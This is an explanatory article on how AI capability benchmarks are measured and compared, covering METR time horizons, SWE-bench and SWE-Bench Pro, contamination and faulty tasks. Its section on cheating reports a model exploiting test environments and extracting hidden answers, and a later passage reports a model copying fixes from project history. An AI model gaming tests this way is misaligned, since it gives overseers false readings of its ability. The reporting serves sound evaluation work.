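A model with a 30% success rate would solve 66% of tasks if given three attempts at each. Comparing an older model's average with a newer model's best of three would show a large improvement even if the models were identical.

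Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are beyond a model. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, for an average success rate of around 50%. If attempts were independent, at least one of six would succeed 98% of the time, but GPT-5 could solve only about two thirds of the tasks. Evaluators therefore can't use the formula to convert between average and best-of-six scores, and need the results of the individual attempts.

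Scoring only the best attempt also hides unreliability. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models in three harness settings on 36 long AI research tasks. No model's best-of-three score differed by more than 0.035 between settings, but Kimi-K2.7-Code's average over three attempts rose by 0.055 when the model moved from Claude Code to its own harness. Best-of-three is a sensible score if the user can tell which attempt worked. Without tests to check the answer, the average is closer to what the user gets.

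### When the model cheats

An automatic grader can reject correct work, as METR's did because of stray spaces, or accept work that evades the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol evaded tasks so often that METR could not get a usable estimate.

METR (2026) tested Sol in June on its 228-task suite. It defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the ReAct harness.

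METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those runs raises the horizon to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as nearly seven full-time working weeks.

A single task shows how the figures can differ so much. Suppose a model makes six attempts. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in one and cheats in three. Its success rate is 33% if the evaluator counts the cheating attempts as failures, 67% if the evaluator drops them and 83% if they count as successes. If the model cheats in all six attempts, its rate under the same three rules is 0%, unknown or 100%.

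When cheats count as failures, the score measures what a model delivers within the rules, which can be less than it is able to do. A model sometimes cheats because it is stuck, but it may also take a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. There is still a good argument for the rule, since an employer who asks for working code and gets a trick has received nothing of use.

If cheats count as successes, a model gets the same credit for finding a loophole as for doing the task. A loophole in a 20-hour task may take no longer to find than one in a 20-minute task, so the model's success rate stops falling as tasks get longer. The estimated time horizon is then far longer than the longest task in the suite.

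Discarding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that the remaining runs are typical. For Sol, it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. Under the standard rule, Sol is slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, which METR puts at about 12 hours. Counting cheats as successes would put Sol far above every earlier model. If newer models cheat more often, the standard rule understates the growth in ability and the lenient rule overstates it. Even the standard rule counts undetected cheating as success, so better detection can lower a new model's score while older models' scores still include undetected cheats.

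METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concludes that Sol is probably not far ahead of other leading models, citing benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is sensible, but it relies partly on the trend, so it can't be evidence that the trend has continued. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

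The best fix is to close the loopholes and rerun the test, as Liu and Han did when they cut off the network. But this changes the tasks, and older models may have used the same loopholes, so testers need to run those models on the revised test too. Telling the model more firmly not to cheat also changes the test, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat.

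### Linking an old test to a new one

Evaluators eventually have to change the tasks. When METR moved from suite 1.0 to 1.1, it added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also altered 53 existing tasks. For 26 of these, METR revised its estimate of how long a person needs, which can change a model's time horizon even if the outcome of every run is unchanged. METR also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

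Evaluators join the two parts of such a curve by running several models on both versions. METR published old and new time horizons for seven models, and also ran three of them on the old tasks in the new software. The table gives the horizons in minutes.

| Model | Suite 1.0 | Old tasks, new software | Suite 1.1 | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | – | 3.5 | −35% |
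| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | – | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | – | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | – | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 | +11% |

Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The middle column shows that the new software lowered the estimate by 7%, and the new tasks then raised it by 19%. For o3, METR also ran the new tasks in the old software. Moving to the new software cut o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 on the old tasks but raised it from 116 to 119 on the new ones. The new tasks increased o3's horizon in both versions of the software, which fits METR's view that the software explains a fairly small share of the changes. GPT-5, whose horizon rose the most, wasn't among the models that METR ran both ways.

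The simplest way to link the old results to the new ones is to multiply every old result by the same factor, but this leaves the growth rate unchanged, and the growth rate did change. The seven horizons fell by about 4% on average (geometric mean), which gives a factor of 0.96. However, the horizons of the two GPT-4 models fell by about half, while those of the other five models rose by about a quarter.

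A better link lets the correction depend on the model's level. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the seven pairs gives approximately

log₂(new minutes) = 1.26 × log₂(old minutes) − 1.53

One doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to about 1.26 doublings on the new one. METR's estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened by the same factor, from 165 days to 131, although the match is partly luck because the two trend lines cover slightly different models. The formula can also estimate the new-suite horizon of a model that METR never retested. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes on suite 1.0, which converts to about 136 on suite 1.1. These estimates are rough because the formula is based on only seven pairs. It gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 440 minutes, while METR measured 320, so a direct measurement is preferable where one exists.

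The models used for the link should range from weak to strong. If METR had rerun only the five newer models, it would have found a modest rise and missed the fall among the older ones. The link is imperfect even for GPT-4, because METR ran the March 2023 version on the new tasks in the old software, before the developer withdrew that version.

The new doubling time lies inside the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but the difference isn't necessarily noise. METR explains that the interval allows for drawing a completely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of theirs. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Estimating both trends on the 102 unchanged tasks would be a further check. METR's November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America, so joining its results to the older curve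 requires a new link.

### Checklist for a like-for-like comparison

- Every model took the same version of the tasks, or several models, from weak to strong, took both versions.
- The harness, its version and its tools are the same for all models. If not, at least one older model has also run in the new setup.
- The network was off, or someone has checked the logs for copied solutions.
- Each model got a similar amount of prompt tuning, on tasks that don't count towards the score.
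- The report gives the budget in tokens, money and time, and shows whether the score was still rising at the limit.
- All scores are averages, or all are the best of the same number of attempts.
- The same grader and the same cheating rule apply to every model, and the report gives the result under the other rules as well.
- The gap between models is larger than the gap between two identical runs of one model.

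## When a benchmark runs out of room or its tasks prove faulty

Even if every model takes the same test under the same conditions, the scores can stop measuring ability. Models may have solved almost every solvable task, or seen the answers in training. SWE-bench had both problems, and its intended successor proved faulty within a year of launch.

### What a SWE-bench task contains

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

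The model gets an issue report, averaging 195 words, and the pre-fix codebase, averaging 438,000 lines. It has to change the code without seeing the tests. The grader then runs "fail-to-pass" tests, which check that the reported problem is gone, and other tests, a median of 51 per task, which check that nothing else has broken. If any test fails, the task counts as unsolved. The human fixes change only about 33 lines on average, so a large part of the work is finding which lines to change.

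The hidden tests come from the original pull request, whose author wrote them to check one particular fix. A different fix can therefore work and still fail the tests, or pass them even though a maintainer would reject it.

### From 2% to 95%, on different tasks

In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench set. By September 2026 the highest score any developer had reported on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, was 95.0%, for Claude Fable 5, according to Morph, a company that sells access to coding models. The two scores are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of tasks.

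OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the set changed because many of the original tasks were unfair. In one, the model had to fix a function that ignored one of its settings, but the hidden test passed only if the code gave a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and discarded the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem.

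GPT-4o solved 16% of the full SWE-bench set and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, so the change of tasks alone doubled its score. If the 500 Verified tasks are typical of those that passed the review, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the discarded ones. This fits OpenAI's view that the filter was probably too strict.

The harness changed as well. Claude 2 wrote patches using files picked out by a search program and, unlike an agent, couldn't explore the code or run anything. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human fix had edited, its score rose to 4.8%. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

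| Date | Model | Task set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Full, 2,294 tasks | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Full, 2,294 tasks | 16% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified, 500 tasks | 33.2% |
| By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified, 500 tasks | 95.0% |

A chart should show this history as two lines, with GPT-4o at the end of one and the start of the other. The Verified line also has smaller breaks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 tasks and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489, because some tasks wouldn't run reliably. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and expects little effect. GPT-5 Mini, for example, would score 59.8% without them instead of 59.9%. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits, which raised scores significantly, so it re-evaluated key models and now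 plots only the new results by default.

### Why percentages bend at both ends

A common statistical assumption is that a model's chance p of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* fits this relationship to the results of 134 systems:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. At 80% the odds are 4, because the model solves four tasks for every one it fails.

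If all the tasks were equally hard and each release raised ability by 1 on this scale, a score of 1.8% would rise over successive releases to 4.7%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The first release gains 3 points, the two in the middle gain 23 each and the last gains 3. Someone looking only at the percentages would see progress speed up and then slow down, although ability grew by the same amount each time.

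The logit scale removes this bend. Compare two steps:

60% to 80%: ln(4) − ln(1.5) = 1.386 − 0.405 ≈ 0.98

80% to 95%: ln(19) − ln(4) = 2.944 − 1.386 ≈ 1.56

The second step is smaller in percentage points but about 1.6 times as large in logits. Swapping the task set raised GPT-4o's score from 16% to 33.2%, a gain of 0.96 logits, which is almost the same as the gain from 60% to 80%.

Differences in difficulty among real tasks can produce a plateau anywhere on the curve. Suppose half the tasks have a difficulty of −3 and the other half a difficulty of +3. Raising a model's ability from −1 to 1 then increases its score only from 45% to 55%, because it already solved most of the easy tasks and still solves few of the hard ones. The logit of the total score rises by only 0.4, although ability rose by 2.

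Logits also magnify errors when scores are close to 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logit, while going from 95% to 96% adds 0.23. Five mis-scored tasks out of 500 would therefore distort the trend about six times as much at 95% as at 50%.

### Faulty tasks and the real ceiling

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were to blame. The company selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

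OpenAI found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue report, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the report. One such task describes a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests cover three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

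The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the maximum score would be 83.6%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, which would put the maximum between 90% and 95%.

The position of the ceiling changes how the slowdown looks. If the highest possible score is C, the logit becomes

ln(p / (C − p))

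If the highest attainable score, C, is 100%, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 in the log-odds of the score as a share of C. If C is 90%, the gain is 0.58. If C is 83.6%, it is 1.25, which is more than the gain from 60% to 80% with C at 100%. So the same six months could have been a stall or a period of rapid progress. Near the top of a faulty benchmark, the estimated growth rate depends mostly on how many tasks are assumed to be broken.

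Later scores also exceeded OpenAI's implied ceiling. Claude Fable 5 scored 95%, which leaves 25 tasks unsolved, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. Some of these tasks may be less broken than the reviewers thought, since OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible", not simply impossible. A strong model may also guess what the hidden tests require from the conventions of the surrounding code, or it may have learned the answer in training.

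### When models have seen the answers

*Contamination* is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed because developers train models on public code, and OpenAI warned of the risk when it released Verified. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue report didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had introduced this setting around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but the knowledge still helped it pass a test that a newcomer would fail.

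OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini could do so given only the task's identification number. All three models had therefore seen some of the material, but the experiment didn't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores "increasingly" reflect exposure is therefore plausible but goes further than its published evidence.

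The possible effect is easy to work out. If a model can recall the solutions to a share c of the tasks and solves a share q of the rest through ability, then

score = c + (1 − c) × q

A model that solves 70% of the tasks whose solutions it doesn't recall will score 73% if it recalls 10% of the solutions and 82% if it recalls 40%. If two successive releases differed only in that recall, the score would rise by 9 points.

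Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, disputes the charge. Press (2026) argues that models don't memorise the answers, because scores on such benchmarks start near 0% even though the answers are public. The low starting scores are good evidence that early exposure didn't help much. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues also found that most models did about equally well on older and newer tasks. But Claude 2 solved under 5% of either group, so memorisation could have explained few successes. Neither argument rules out that models trained after the benchmark became popular remember more. In June 2026, the SWE-bench website still described Verified as a set for "reliable evaluation".

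### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the new benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, and the reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Human experts added a list of requirements to each problem so that models wouldn't have to guess them. Scale took the public tasks from projects with restrictive "copyleft" licences to discourage developers from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from the private codebases of startups.

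OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These figures aren't directly comparable either. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score at launch. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored 36.3% when Scale ran it at its high reasoning setting, with no cost limit and up to 250 turns, and Scale's leaderboard now lists it at 41.8%. In logits, the rise to 80.3% is 2.60 from the launch score but only 1.74 from 41.8%, so about a third of the apparent progress may come from better test conditions. Scale also removed some outdated tests in February 2026, including ones that passed only if the year was 2025. The best score on Scale's own leaderboard is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

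In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. An automated filter flagged 286 of the public tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set), and teams of five engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, five months after making it. In one broken task, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions asked for one space but the hidden test expected two.

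Some of these faults can raise scores. The engineers found that the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Another 24.7% had faults that mostly penalise correct work, which would put the highest achievable score near 75%, or about 77% by the agents' count. But according to Morph, Anthropic reports 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, so many of the supposedly broken tasks must be passable.

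Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated the grading errors directly. Morph reports its finding that SWE-Bench Pro's graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If these rates apply to all wrong and all correct solutions, and a model truly solves a share q of the tasks, then

score = 0.76q + 0.085(1 − q) = 0.085 + 0.675q

A model that solved nothing would score 8.5%, a perfect one would score 76%, and a real gain of 10 points would show up as a gain of 6.75 points. The highest reported scores don't fit these figures, which suggests that error rates differ between models.

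One reason could be that the task files included the project's full history, so an agent could search it for the future fix and copy it. A user of the mini-SWE-agent harness reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 21 of 100 tasks. The harness's maintainers closed the report in March 2026. This differs from contamination because the model finds the answer during the test. Evaluators can prevent it by deleting the later history, as Epoch AI does for Verified.

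The private tasks help check for contamination, though they may also be harder. Morph lists three leading models that were run on both sets in mini-SWE-agent. From the public to the private tasks, scores fell by 4.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 10.0 for Muse Spark 1.1 and 15.7 for GPT-5.4. The drops should be more alike if difficulty were the only cause, but each private score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so chance could explain much of the difference between them.

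Scale released a second version in September 2026, with 642 validated public tasks, no network access for the agent and a separate environment for grading. According to Morph, Scale found that the reference solutions pass all 642 tasks. Every task therefore has at least one passing answer, but a task whose tests demand a particular function name would also pass this check, because its reference solution uses that name. OpenAI judged at least 200 of the old version's tasks to be broken, but the new version has only 89 fewer tasks, so Scale must have repaired many of those tasks or disagreed with OpenAI about them.

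No single benchmark had taken over by late 2026. OpenAI named no replacement and called for new tests written by experienced developers. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already switched its coding index to DeepSWE in June because on SWE-Bench Pro, models could copy answers from the project history. The Decoder reports that the switch alone raised the score of GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

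### Why new benchmarks start low and climb fast

Jimenez and colleagues write that tasks must be "challenging enough to stump existing models". In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) likewise call their benchmark "substantially more challenging" than its predecessor. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, adopted it for its public dashboard as a more difficult coding test, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. These choices are sensible, but they mean that scores on a new benchmark almost always start near the bottom of the curve, just before the steep part. This also weakens Press's argument about memorisation, because benchmark makers look for tasks on which scores start low.

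When SWE-Bench Pro came out, the top models scored over 70% on Verified and about 23% on Pro. If three further releases each raised ability by 1 logit, Verified scores would rise from 75% to 89%, 96% and then 98%, a total gain of 23 points. Pro scores would rise from 23% to 45%, 69% and then 86%, a gain of 63 points. To anyone who followed Verified until it flattened and then switched to Pro, progress would appear to speed up suddenly, although ability had grown at the same rate throughout.

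Choosing individual tasks because a model failed them also makes its starting score too low. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the benchmark's makers keep only the 50 or so that it fails on the first try. Its starting score on those tasks is 0%, but it would solve about half of them on a second try without having improved. The makers can avoid this false gain by discarding the attempts they used for selection and running the model again to get its starting score.

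Morph lists eight models with developer-reported scores on both Verified and Pro, and treats the drop from Verified to Pro as a measure of how much Verified overstates ability. The drop is 26.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.0 for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's drop is smaller in points because the percentage scale compresses differences near the top. In logits, which correct for this compression, its drop is the largest of the eight at 1.56, compared with 1.26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and between 1.05 and 1.37 for the other six.

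## Measuring task difficulty in human working time

A percentage score depends on how hard the tasks are, so 80% on SWE-bench Verified is not equivalent to 80% on SWE-Bench Pro. METR tries to avoid this problem by measuring difficulty in human working time. An evaluator can then add harder tasks and keep the same scale, provided that the human times are accurate and that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

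### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

The 228 tasks in METR's suite 1.1 come from RE-Bench, a broader collection of software tasks called HCAST, and a set of much shorter exercises. An easy task, such as looking up a fact online, takes a person about four minutes. Training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) takes about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Each task has to be one connected piece of work. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

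METR then times skilled people on the tasks, runs the AI model on each task six times and records every run as a success or a failure. Success rates tend to be high on the shortest tasks and low on the longest, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the decline. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is

logit(p) = a − b × log₂(t)

The logit is the same log-odds scale that straightened out the SWE-bench percentages. Since log₂(1) is zero, a is the model's logit on a one-minute task. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the logit by b. At a 50% chance of success the logit is zero, so the time horizon is

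t = 2^(a/b)

Take an invented model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6. Its horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. On a 16-minute task its logit is 4.2 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.8, which is an 86% chance of success. On a task of 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) the logit is −1.8 and the chance is 14%. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate q:

t = 2^((a − logit(q))/b)

The logit of 80% is 1.39, so this model's 80% horizon is 26 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

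METR groups its 228 tasks into 79 families because some are close variants of each other. If every task counted equally, a family of 16 would have 16 times the influence of a task in a family of its own. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 has only four times the influence. As the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian point out in their re-analysis, the fit doesn't use the models' release dates. METR adds the dates only when it draws the chart, so the method doesn't assume the exponential growth that the chart shows.

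### Where the human times come from

METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR estimates the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that people completed in 1, 2 and 4 hours is rated at 2 hours.

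For 29% of the tasks, about 66 in all, METR couldn't get a valid time this way and uses an expert's estimate instead. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If both counts use the same definition, 84% of these long tasks rely on an expert's estimate, compared with about 20% of the shorter ones.

Even the measured times can be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its contractors start without knowing the project. But leaving out failed attempts makes the times too short. If two people finish a task in 2 hours and two others give up after 6, METR records a 2-hour task, although an employer would have paid for 16 hours to get two solutions.

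The essayist Nathan Witkin objects that METR bases its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". He is right that the sample is small and unusual, but the effect on the trend depends on the kind of error this causes. If ordinary programmers need twice as long as METR's contractors on every task, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same.

The growth rate is wrong only if the proportional error changes with the length of the task. Suppose METR overstates the length of long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, so that one doubling on its scale is 0.8 of a doubling in a typical expert's time. A measured doubling time of four months would then correspond to five months. This error is hard to rule out when experts have guessed the length of most long tasks, and it would affect the newest models most.

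Timing only a few people per task matters less in the middle of the suite, where errors in the time estimates partly cancel out across dozens of tasks. Errors are much less likely to cancel out among the longest tasks, where a model's horizon may depend on a handful of tasks.

### The published series

The table gives METR's estimates on suite 1.1. The last column divides the upper end of the 95% interval by the lower end.

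| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min | 3.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 min | 58–170 min | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 4.3 |
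| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | 6.5 |

The first six rows are from METR's January 2026 release. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, and the one for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-5.6 Sol is missing because it cheated, and METR could not get a usable estimate as a result.

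The intervals for neighbouring models overlap heavily. GPT-5's interval extends to 8 hours, well above the estimate for Opus 4.5. The ranking is somewhat more certain than the overlap suggests, because both models took the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, both models' estimates will be too high.

The last two rows also reflect METR's correction on 3 March 2026 of what it described in its update log as "a regularization mistake". The correction lowered METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6 from 870 minutes, or 14.5 hours, as reported by akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*, to about 12 hours. Lewis's later figures, 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, are 17% and 8% below the originals. The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shrank from a factor of 2.7 to about 2.5.

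Regularisation is a penalty that keeps the numbers in a fitted formula from becoming extreme. METR's log has only one line about the mistake, but too strong a penalty would be consistent with the pattern. It would make b too small and the curve too flat. The flatter curve would still have to match the model's overall success rate, so it would pivot around the middle of the suite.

When the curve pivots, the 50% point moves to longer tasks for a model that solves more than half the tasks. The invented model above has a logit of 1.2 on 32-minute tasks. If a penalty cut b from 0.6 to 0.5 but left that logit unchanged, the horizon would rise from 128 to 169 minutes, even with the same outcome on every run. The 50% point moves more for stronger models because it lies further from the pivot.

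### Why the intervals widen at the top

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. For Opus 4.6, the suite had few longer ones. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that should take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four of them reliably. The five it never solved provide much of the evidence that limits how high the estimate can go.

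When a model succeeds on nearly every task, its results show that the curve is high but not how steeply it falls. Suppose METR knows that a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, but the slope b could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. The horizon is about 8 hours if b is 0.7 and about 22 hours if b is 0.4. A middle value of 0.55 gives 11.5 hours, so the range extends about three times as far above the estimate as below it. Opus 4.6's interval is even more lopsided, extending 7 hours below the estimate and 54 above.

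METR's way of calculating intervals adds to the effect. METR randomly draws task families from the suite, then tasks within each family and runs of each task, allowing repeats at every level. It then refits the curve to see how much the horizon moves. Some draws leave out the hardest tasks.

If the tasks that a model never solved belonged to only three of the 79 families, about 5% of draws would miss all three, and the estimated horizon in those draws would rise sharply. Only 2.5% of draws lie above the upper end of a 95% interval, so its position would depend mostly on draws with no unsolved tasks. This may be why the upper end is higher for Opus 4.6 (66 hours) than for Mythos Preview (55 hours), although Mythos Preview is the stronger model, and neither upper end is strong evidence of what either model can do.

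These intervals account for the choice of tasks and for random variation between runs, but not for errors in the human times. If experts have overestimated the times for all the long tasks by half, the whole interval for Opus 4.6 is too high. Lee quotes David Rein of METR on such results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody can tell from Opus 4.6's result whether progress sped up in early 2026. The interval supports his conclusion, since it includes both a small improvement on Opus 4.5 and a tenfold one.

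Adding longer tasks makes the estimates more precise. Suite 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in suite 1.0, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval dropped from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But only 5 of the new suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes longer tasks, and the chart still shows some AI capabilities improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. The update's title describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure", and cost is one likely reason. Timing four attempts at a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed in its speedrun study, that costs $24,000 for a single task, and some attempts may fail. Evaluators will be tempted to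 rely on estimates for these tasks too, which would let them add hard tasks without making the scale more accurate.

### When longer tasks aren't harder for AI

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes breaks this assumption. To find it, they let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. Their simpler formula is

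logit(p) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

Here f is a smooth curve that can bend but never falls. Each AI system has its own ability a, and all systems share b and f. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line everywhere, but it is close to straight only outside the flat stretch.

Suppose, as an invented example, that task difficulty rises by 1 unit with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where each doubling adds only 0.2 units. A model's horizon would then grow fifteenfold, from 2 minutes to 30 (3.9 doublings), with a gain in ability of only 0.8 units. Outside that range, the same gain would less than double the horizon, for example from 30 minutes to 52.

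Similarly, if an evaluator slightly misjudges the ability of a model in this range, the model's estimated horizon can be several times too long or too short.

Nguyen and Fithian's fuller version gives each task its own difficulty, which is f plus one adjustment for the task's family and another for the task itself. So a 20-minute task can be much harder or easier than its length suggests. The fuller version also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs of the same task. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. An evaluator therefore learns much less from six runs of one task than from six runs of different tasks, and the fuller version gives repeated runs less weight.

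A more flexible formula will always fit the data it was built on at least as well as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested the predictions on tasks that weren't used for fitting. They split the 79 families into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted success on the fifth, then repeated this until they had predicted every group. Keeping each family in a single group matters because otherwise a formula could do well just because a near-copy of the test task was used to fit it.

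They scored the predictions in four ways. One was the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted chance and the outcome. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the model succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. Another score tests the 50% horizon by penalising every failure on a task shorter than the horizon and every success on a longer one. Combining the four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 measures. Both of their formulas beat the straight-line version on all 12.

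The straight-line version used as the baseline already did better than METR's published method on 11 of the 12 measures. It comes from a March 2026 METR research note by Alexander Barry and uses the same b for every AI system, while METR's headline figures use a separate b for each.

The gains come mostly from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For some of these, the new estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals, but for most individual systems the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The formulas nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the correction hardly affects the estimates for Opus 4.5 and its successors, but it matters a good deal for measuring growth from GPT-4 onwards.

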